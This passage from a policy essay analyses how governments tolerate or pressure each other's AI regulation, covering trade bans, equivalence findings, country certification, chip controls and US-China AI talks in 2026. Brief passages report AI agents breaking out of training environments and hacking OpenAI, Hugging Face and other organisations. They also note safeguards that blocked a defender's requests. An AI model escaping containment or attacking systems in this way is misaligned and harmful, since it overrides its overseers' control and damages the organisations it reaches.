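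A lead could also make an agreement easier to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that pauses while a follower six months behind secretly keeps going. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The time available also shrinks during a pause, since both countries keep adding chips. Under the paper's assumptions, a voluntary agreement can last almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

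Whether the United States can get the lead is less certain. IFP estimates the current lead at about eight months and thinks it could exceed two years in the best case, if chip controls were much tighter and American companies stopped Chinese developers from copying their models' abilities. The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore requires several difficult policies to work together.

The argument's main weakness is that it gives too little weight to the country that falls behind. A second-placed developer can also cause a disaster, but the model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that only the winner can, so the losers' carelessness has no effect in it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may behave differently from people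 playing a game, but the result suggests that an American lead could make American developers safer and Chinese ones more reckless. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Seeking a lead can also create the race that is supposed to justify it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans and their associates almost entirely created the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence. Even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story is widely believed. Chinese leaders who expected to fall permanently behind might even consider a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from its own restraint because such a war with a country of similar strength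 would be extremely damaging.

The history of nuclear arms control gives little support to the argument that a large advantage leads to successful talks. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972, when they were close to parity. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they show that a large advantage is neither necessary nor sufficient for talks to succeed.

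The argument also depends on Americans using the lead to be more careful, a premise that Anthropic leaves largely unstated. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing. IFP is more explicit and suggests that companies could move computing power from automated AI research to safety and security. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. If the United States promised to use its lead this way, and let China verify that it did, Chinese officials would have more reason to negotiate, because they would not have to accept the disadvantage before learning the terms.

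IFP wants the United States to extend its lead while using its existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare methods of verification. That seems wiser than waiting for a larger lead before starting serious talks, since verification takes years to develop and the larger lead may never come.

### Lowering one's own standards

A government can also respond to a rival's weak rules by weakening its own. This gives up the stricter rules without changing the rival's, so it is neither toleration nor pressure. Abiri calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

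Abiri argues against expecting a lasting lead, because AI abilities spread fast as researchers change jobs, developers publish model weights, and training methods get cheaper. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These figures are old, and users' preferences in conversation are a poor measure of skill at hacking or research, where tests in 2026 still found a clear American lead. But even a lead of eight months, which is IFP's estimate, is a short-lived benefit to accept in exchange for weaker protection.

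Abiri draws on other industries to assess the burden of rules. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which firms test products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also cites Bradford's argument that Europe lags in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and immigration and labour laws. China's own rules have also caused delays, with a mandatory assessment holding up Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months.

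The sandbox and the drug reforms show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison that matters to a government thinking of scrapping its rules. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. So the evidence refutes the claim that safety rules must cripple an industry, but a particular AI rule could still cost too much.

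Abiri's argument about security is the most persuasive. Deregulation removes tools that governments need against AI-generated disinformation, such as marks showing where an image came from, and it weakens checks on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because AI capabilities spread, a dangerous model that country A hurries to build may soon reach A's enemies. Country B's leaders can then cite A's deregulation to justify their own, and both countries become less safe, which is what Abiri's title means by "mutually assured deregulation."

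The best defence of cutting rules accepts much of this but argues that being careful alone is dangerous. In Gan's model of two countries, some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall risk. They slow the leader late in the race, when a follower that keeps racing can catch up, with very capable systems but weaker safety knowledge. If A has an eight-month lead and adopts rules that delay it by a year, the most powerful AI may end up in the country A trusts least.

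The argument is serious, but it applies to fewer rules than its supporters suggest. A rule that delays A's developers by one month leaves most of an eight-month lead intact. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections cause hardly any delay. Rules on guarding model weights help preserve the lead, which a theft could erase overnight. Other rules protect people in A from products sold there, and a hospital in A needs that protection whatever B's developers are doing. Gan concludes that rivals should restrain themselves together and verify that they have done so.

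The defence is therefore a reason to redesign or postpone rules that cause long delays, after estimating the delay and comparing it with the lead. If a rule is too burdensome for A to keep alone, A can make it take effect only when B adopts an equivalent rule, instead of repealing it. This gives B's government an offer to consider and A's developers time to prepare.

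## Means of pressure, from criticism to trade bans

A government that dislikes another country's AI rules can do anything from making a critical speech to threatening an air strike. Some of the measures that look like pressure are really ordinary self-protection. Two tests help to tell them apart:

1. Does the measure protect the government's own territory, or does it try to change the other country's rules? A protective measure would still be worth keeping if the other country were certain never to change.
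2. Would the measure end if the other country came to protect people equally well by different means? If not, the government wants something besides protection, such as a copy of its own law, an advantage for its companies or a weaker rival.

Suppose state A thinks that state B tests AI models too lightly. The tests sort four possible measures like this:

| What A does | Protects A, or tries to change B's rules? | Ends if B protects people equally well by other means? |
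|---|---|---|
| Bars B's models from its hospitals unless they have passed a test as good as A's | Protects A | Yes |
| Bars B's models from its hospitals unless they have passed A's own test | Protects A | No |
| Taxes B's exports until B's rules protect people as well as A's | Tries to change B's rules | Yes |
| Taxes B's exports until B copies A's law | Tries to change B's rules | No |

Neither hospital rule stops B from governing itself as it likes, so both are compatible with toleration. But if A insists on its own test, it costs B's developers more than safety requires, and A may be doing it to shelter its own companies. If A imposes a tax that ends once B's protection is as good as A's, A tolerates B's choice of laws and institutions but not its low level of protection. A would need a strong reason for such a tax, such as a serious danger to its own people. If the tax lasts until B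 copies A's law, A tolerates neither, and the tax is very hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Criticism and shared incident reports

Public criticism is meant to change B's rules, but B can usually ignore it without serious consequences, so A can criticise a regime and still tolerate it. The second test can guide what A says. Under that test, A should say that B's models help novices break into hospital networks, which is a danger B could remove in several ways, rather than that B has no licensing law, which criticises B for being different.

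Under shared incident reporting, regulators tell one another when a model escapes its test environment or helps with an attack. A learns about flaws that could affect its own hospitals, and it asks B for information rather than for different rules. A can do this while tolerating B's rules, even though the reporting would continue if B became as protective as A, since both would still find the reports useful. Reporting becomes pressure only if A punishes B for not taking part.

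Regulators would need a common way to rate how serious an incident was. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries agree on risk categories modeled on the scale nuclear agencies use to grade accidents. The timing of public reports is more delicate for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents, because reporting a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. Regulators would often have to share a report privately first.

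Criticism can also do a lot of economic damage when an official body publishes it as a list. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they have agreed to fix them, and on a blacklist if they are not cooperating. It asks other governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries. Grey-listing does not restrict transactions, but banks may still cut ties with a listed country to save on compliance costs and avoid trouble with their own regulators.

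Early studies of the grey list found mixed and often small effects. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It put the total cost, including increased outflows, at about 1% of annual GDP.

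Different samples can't explain most of the gap between the two estimates, because Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall in capital inflows of only about 2.5% even in emerging and developing economies. Their smaller figure is probably more reliable because they compared several methods and tried to separate the effect of the listing from what banks had already done while the FATF was still evaluating the country. Even 1% of GDP is a large loss from a measure that is formally only a warning.

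The FATF is trying to change countries' rules, though its evaluations increasingly look at how well a system works in practice, which leaves some room for different laws. Much of the penalty remains after a country has fixed its system and the FATF has taken it off the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40–70% of the lost flows came back, possibly because banking relationships take longer to rebuild than to end.

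It is less clear what the grey list has achieved. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, and adds that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Lagarda and Verastegui did not study whether laundering fell, but they cite other researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance.

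A government considering a similar list for AI should therefore have evidence strong enough to justify a sanction. Insurers and cloud companies might leave a listed country much as banks do. The burden would also fall unevenly. Banking inflows fell by about 2.1% of quarterly GDP in grey-listed emerging and developing economies, but by 0.9% in advanced ones. An AI list could hurt a small country with no frontier developer and barely affect the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based.

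### Conditions on products

The EU AI Act shows how a government can impose conditions on foreign developers without telling their governments what to do. The Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw models protect people in Europe and would be worth having even if no other country changed its laws. The French company Mistral must follow the same rules as its American and Chinese competitors. If other countries copy the Act, or companies follow it worldwide for convenience, that is a side effect that European officials may welcome.

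Some of the Act's duties reach further into foreign companies than a check on a finished product would. A developer in California, for example, may have to notify the Commission before it has finished its model. This duty is still mainly protective, because a test of the finished model could miss dangers that arose in training. It would be harder to defend applying EU rules to models the developer never offers in Europe, unless those models endangered Europeans in some other way.

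The Act does less well on the second test. Compliance depends on the provider and the model rather than the foreign regime, so better rules in California don't release a Californian company from its European duties. If American auditors had already run an equally good safety evaluation, repeating it in Europe would cost money and add little safety. The Commission could reduce this duplication by accepting the foreign results.

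Market conditions also can't stop every danger. If the EU bans a Chinese open-weight model, European hospitals will probably stop using it, but a criminal in another country can still download it and use it to attack those hospitals. The measures that fit best with toleration are therefore weak against some of the cross-border dangers that give A its best reason to object. To deal with those dangers, A has to affect what happens in B.

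The United States used an import ban to try to change how other countries caught shrimp. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, so American trawlers had to fit turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. In 1989 Congress barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that might harm the turtles, unless the US government certified that the exporting country's programme for protecting them was comparable to the American one. Guidelines issued in 1996 in effect required the programme to be essentially the same.

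India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 1998 its Appellate Body ruled against the United States. According to the WTO, the United States lost because it discriminated between members, not because it tried to protect the environment. It had given countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical help, money and more time to adapt, but had not offered the same to the four Asian countries. The Appellate Body also objected that American officials checked whether other countries had a matching programme but not whether that programme suited local conditions.

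The United States kept the ban but issued more flexible guidelines in 1999. According to the WTO's 2001 report on the case, a country could now qualify if its devices were "comparable in effectiveness" to the American ones and it made a credible effort at enforcement, including monitoring. Malaysia complained again and lost. The Appellate Body saw "an important difference" between demanding essentially the same programme and demanding a comparably effective one, according to IATP, an American institute that works on farming and trade.

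That is nearly the same as the second test. Both versions of the shrimp ban tried to change what other countries' fishing fleets did, so neither tolerated those countries' fishing rules, but the 1999 version at least let them choose their own means. If A barred goods over B's AI rules, the rulings suggest that A should specify the protection it wants, give every country the same time and help, and let B show that a different system works equally well. Comparing the two systems would be harder than it was for shrimp fishing, because engineers can count the turtles that escape but have no way to count the disasters that AI rules prevent.

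### Equivalence findings

A government can also examine a foreign regime once and, if it is good enough, stop checking each company. The EU does this for personal data. Its law restricts sending such data abroad, but the Commission can make an "adequacy" finding for a country whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can then flow there without extra safeguards (Rijo 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). The foreign law need not copy the EU's, so the policy does well on the second test. It also does fairly well on the first, because it is meant to protect Europeans' data, even though it gives other countries a reason to change their laws.

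Deciding what counts as equivalent has been difficult, particularly in the case of the United States. The Commission approved an arrangement called Safe Harbour in 2000. The EU's highest court struck down that approval in October 2015, after Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained that American authorities could access the data Facebook sent to the United States. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, and the court struck that down in July 2020.

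*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the reasons for the second ruling. American surveillance programmes weren't limited to what was strictly necessary, and Europeans couldn't enforce their rights against the American authorities in court. The United States had appointed an ombudsperson to hear complaints, but the court found that the ombudsperson's independence wasn't sufficiently guaranteed and that the ombudsperson had no power to bind the intelligence services. The United States could have closed these specific gaps in protection without adopting the EU's data law.

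The Commission adopted a third decision in July 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, 2025). It came under attack again after the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator the arrangement relies on, need not be independent of the president. The privacy group noyb argued that the ruling had major implications for the transfers (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026), and Schrems announced another lawsuit (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026). European and American officials said in November that the arrangement was still sound (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

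The history shows why someone other than the government should be able to review an equivalence finding. The Commission had strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep data flowing to the United States, and the court twice found that the Commission had been too generous. Governments will have similar reasons to call an ally's AI rules equivalent. Independent review does make the arrangement less predictable, because a single ruling can strike down a finding that companies rely on.

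When the court struck down Privacy Shield, it upheld another way to send data abroad, in which the exporter and the recipient sign standard contract clauses promising adequate protection. They must stop the transfer if the recipient can't keep the promise. An AI version would let a careful developer in a weakly regulated country prove that it is safe, for example by hiring outside testers. But contracts don't bind governments, as the court noted. Even a developer that promised to delay a dangerous release couldn't guarantee that its government would never order it to hand over the model.

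Adequacy findings can also cover a single territory or sector within a country, which could be useful for AI. The EU could in principle treat the incident reports that California requires as equivalent to its own without approving American AI policy as a whole. It would have to check that California enforces its reporting law and that the federal government hasn't overridden it.

### Certifying countries

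With adequacy findings, each government judges the others by its own standard. Trager, Harack and colleagues propose that states instead create an International AI Organization to judge every country by a shared standard. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, the organisation would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

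American aviation policy already works partly this way. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the FAA judges each country's ability to oversee its airlines, not the airlines themselves, against standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The assessors look at eight elements, including laws, inspectors' training, licensing, surveillance and how the regulator resolves safety problems.

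The FAA puts a country that meets the standards in Category 1. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American flights but can't add new ones, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Costa Rica lost its Category 1 rating after a 2018 assessment, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and had regained it by April 2025. The FAA's list from that month put China in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2. Their ratings suggest that a government can judge a rival's regulator on safety grounds and find it good enough.

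The aviation ratings do well on both tests. They protect passengers flying to and from the United States, and a country can recover its rating by meeting an international standard, without copying American law. The restriction is mild enough to give the country time to fix its problems. It is harder to say how many lives the ratings have saved. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft and navigation must account for much of the improvement.

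For AI, the proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards. Even a few major countries could start, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In one illustration, developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. AI companies and large data centres would need licences too, and the data centres couldn't sell computing power to unlicensed developers.
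3. National regulators supervise the companies. A country that can't afford its own inspectors could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for it, but would still have to punish violations itself.
4. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies those that meet the standards.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. If a carmaker in state C designed its brakes with a model trained in uncertified state B, certified states would refuse the car.
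6. They can also refuse to export AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries.

In a stronger version, a country has to write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this solves a common treaty problem, in which every member would rather leave the cost of punishing violators to others. With the bans already in law, enforcement happens by default. But this version is harder to launch, and if one large market left, others could follow.

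An import ban gives B a reason to join only if the states that have joined buy enough of its goods. Suppose B earns $10 billion a year in profit from goods made with its AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $4 billion a year. If certified states buy 20% of those goods and B can't sell them elsewhere, staying out costs B $2 billion, so it stays out. If they buy half, staying out costs $5 billion, and B has a reason to join. A group of small countries could therefore enforce a ban for years without changing B's rules.

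The design also involves trade-offs. A private body could update its standards quickly, but a UN agency would have more legitimacy. Powerful countries may refuse to join unless they get extra influence, which weaker countries will resent. National regulators would keep most of their companies' technical secrets from international inspectors, but the organisation would need some of that knowledge to write good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest letting a country recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, though they admit this might make the recommendation less persuasive.

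The import ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can see where an aircraft comes from, but they can't tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design its brakes. Companies would have to keep records of the AI they used, and dishonest companies could leave some out. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban on offering uncertified models directly would be easier to enforce, but would put less pressure on B.

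Certifying countries can also be unfair to careful companies. If B fails its audit, its most responsible developer loses customers along with its most reckless one. The 1998 shrimp ruling criticised the United States for a similar practice, turning away shrimp caught with approved devices only because they came from uncertified countries. The organisation could let a developer in B qualify by accepting the same tests and inspections as developers elsewhere. This would weaken the pressure on B's government, but it would be fairer and still keep dangerous products out.

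Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions could be legal under WTO rules, which allow exceptions to protect life, health and essential security interests. A panel would consider how important the interest is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. It is easy to show that the interest is important if AI threatens many lives. For a ban on ordinary goods, it is harder to show that no less restrictive alternative is reasonably available, because a car designed with help from an uncertified model may be safe, and testing its brakes would restrict trade less than banning it.

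The result on the first test is mixed, because refusing to use dangerous models protects the certified states, but refusing harmless cars is an attempt to change B's rules. The basic version could pass the second test if the organisation judged results and let each country choose its own methods, as Trager and colleagues intend. Their sketch of three licences is less flexible, since a country might control developers equally well through state testing or strict liability. The strong version fails the second test, because a country could have the safest AI in the world and still be refused a certificate because it wouldn't ban other countries' goods.

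The case for a trade ban also depends on which harms the standards cover. Trager and colleagues want the system to cover harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. A ban is easier to defend for models that help with biological weapons than for a biased hiring tool used only in B.

Later proposals have kept parts of the idea. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, together with an agreement on chips. Access to advanced chips would be a key reason to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes mutual recognition of countries' AI rules, with regular reviews. Neither has yet produced a body that certifies countries.

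Researchers have begun to grade foreign AI governance regimes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives countries credit for cross-border cooperation if, for example, they have signed agreements with foreign regulators, taken part in joint AI investigations or issued decisions about foreign AI providers. These are useful signs that a country can work with others, but weaker evidence that it protects anyone. Anyone certifying a regime would also be unable to see some of its rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security, partly because governments often don't publish their rules in these areas, and an outsider can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist.

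### Withholding chips

Under export controls, a government lists goods by technical features, such as a chip's processing power, and companies need a licence to send them to certain countries or customers. Officials consider what the goods can do, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will use them for. American controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can apply to a manufacturer in Taiwan. A buyer may still be able to smuggle chips, or to rent them in a third country's data centre if the rules don't cover remote use.

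Export controls work better when the main suppliers cooperate. Groups of governments already coordinate controls on missile technology and on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Members exchange information about sensitive sales, and under "no undercut" policies they try not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Trager and colleagues point out that these groups have long dealt with general-purpose goods such as laboratory equipment, so the many peaceful uses of AI chips don't make controls impossible.

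American chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, but they don't require China to adopt safer rules. The controls depend mainly on the chips' performance and on American worries about China's military and technological strength, so the same chips would still need the same licences even if China introduced the best testing system in the world. They therefore fail the second test. A government can have good reasons for such controls, but it can't honestly present them as a response to weak safety rules.

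On the first test, chip controls can be protective. Keeping advanced chips from a rival's army may make A safer whatever happens to B's AI laws. A government could even withhold the chips while tolerating B's safety regime, because its objection would be to their military use. The controls will still affect B's developers, and B's officials may not believe A's explanation. A could show that it cares about testing by applying the same condition to a friendly country whose rules are equally weak.

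To turn chip controls into pressure for safety, A would have to say what B must do to get the chips. It could offer a fixed number of chips in return for outside tests of B's most capable models, with inspectors to check that the tests take place. B would also have to believe that A will deliver. Trager and colleagues would make certification necessary for receiving advanced chips but probably not sufficient, since governments have other reasons to refuse to supply them. If B expects A to keep refusing for military reasons, the offer gives B little reason to improve its tests.

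### Threats of force

The most extreme proposal is to threaten a military attack on a country that won't stop dangerous AI development. In a 2023 article in *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Supporters of such threats argue that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, that sanctions may work too slowly, and that large data centres are hard to hide. Critics reply that the other country could mistake a limited strike for the start of a wider war, possibly a nuclear one, and that the attackers could be wrong about what the data centre was doing. Threats could also drive the work into secret sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret, and international inspectors uncovered much of the programme only after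 the 1991 Gulf War. An attack to stop an imminent catastrophe might count as self-protection under the first test, but the attacker would need far better evidence than anyone has had about an AI system so far. Threatening to bomb a country unless it changes its testing rules is coercion and incompatible with toleration, even if the new rules would be an improvement.

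## How governments have treated each other's AI rules

Governments seldom say that they tolerate another country's AI rules, so outsiders have to infer this from their other statements and actions. This is hard because a government often does several things at once. Within five days in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls on China, Donald Trump discussed AI safety with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and two committee chairmen in Congress criticised American companies for using Chinese models.

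### The United States and China

American complaints are mostly about Chinese companies and models rather than Chinese law. One is about distillation, training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. ABC News's *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American systems. Another complaint is that criminals and spies misuse Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

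Some American researchers instead object to Chinese rules on free-speech grounds. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, point out that China's generative AI rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They worry that China is promoting its governance model abroad and want democracies to offer an alternative based on free speech.

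Only the complaint about misuse is clearly about weak protection. The complaint about distillation is largely commercial, although a copied model may also gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The objection to censorship is that China controls too much, and tighter safety testing would not resolve it.

In Beijing's account, the United States creates much of the danger itself and uses safety to defend its lead. Chinese officials say that Washington is suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Before the first AI talks in September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as a list of China's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), there were two:

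1. The two countries should distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition.
2. The United States should show that any rules bind its own companies equally. Before asking China to restrict models, it should investigate companies such as Anthropic and submit them to outside audits.

Both conditions are reasonable, because American chip controls mix security with competition, and most of the known escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026 involved American models. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). The second condition is close to Forst's idea of reciprocity, under which a state demands only what it would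 accept itself.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of the second condition. It cites investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, the audits Illinois will require from 2028, and lawsuits to make the federal testing framework public. This assessment seems generous, since the audits are more than a year away and the framework was still secret. China doesn't fully meet the condition either, because a think tank under its industry ministry has anonymised most of the results from its tests of Chinese models.

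Beijing also objects to American coalitions. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not divide along ideological lines or form closed circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development while keeping the chip controls, the ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

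Chinese leaders may also object to the American regime on safety grounds. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party believes it can manage Chinese developers, and is more afraid that an American company under pressure from investors will release a model nobody can control. This is an inference by American analysts, but it fits Xi's repeated insistence on human control. If it is correct, each government thinks the other's regime is weaker. Chinese state media say Washington asked for talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times (2026).

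### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first official AI exchange of Trump's second term in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry said the exchange was part of the two countries' trade consultations, the business outlet Yicai reports in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

A few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House also promised another exchange "by November", while China promised one "in November".

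More seriously, neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face might qualify, or the channel might cover only attacks on government systems.

Trump's public remarks didn't match the diplomacy. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If Trump had no objection to China's rules, leaving them alone would be indifference rather than toleration. Bessent objects to Chinese models but still wants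 to exchange information about them, which is much closer to toleration.

It isn't clear whether the November session took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two countries had held technical-level talks but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

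Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation and human control, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Yet Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

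Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits both armed forces equally, so neither side has to accept the other's judgement of its rules. But it doesn't cover civilian models, and AsiaOne mentions no means of checking compliance. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't describe a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 23 November the Brookings Institution was holding an event called *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

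The dialogue and the channel are compatible with toleration, as shared incident reporting generally is. They are also modest enough for rivals to accept, but their value depends on whether officials use them when a warning would embarrass their own side.

### Chips and open models

The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. They concern chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries' data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, exporters now need licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

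Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Direct sales matter less for now. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

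Like the earlier chip controls, the rule offers Chinese developers nothing in return for safer testing, so it doesn't pressure them to improve AI safety. The United States could therefore keep the rule while tolerating China's safety regime. But China had asked the United States to separate security from competition, and the rule took effect on the day the two countries' leaders discussed safety, so the timing gave China an obvious reason for suspicion.

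On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), they found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

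A ban limited to those uses would protect American systems and leave Chinese law alone. The recommended ban depends on a model's origin, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by testing its models thoroughly. Origin can matter for security, because a tester might miss a hidden flaw and the Chinese government might be able to pressure a supplier. But a government that cared only about flaws would check American models the same way. The proposal to build up American open models also has a clear commercial benefit.

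A broader ban could leave defenders worse off. When Hugging Face tried to use closed American models against the intruding agents in July, their safeguards blocked its requests. According to Roytburg, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had fought the attack with a Chinese open model instead.

So far the US federal government has restricted Chinese open models less than the leading American ones. It made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but it left Chinese open models out of its testing framework. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration considered acting against the Chinese models but faced strong opposition from American technology companies. This fits the definition of toleration, since officials object to the models but have a reason to leave them alone. That reason seems to be the models' usefulness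 to American companies rather than respect for China's right to make its own rules.

The clearest public demand by China or the United States for a change in the other's oversight came from Chinese state television, which asked for investigations and audits of American developers. The United States has mostly left Chinese safety law alone while trying to limit what Chinese developers can build.

### The European Union and the United States

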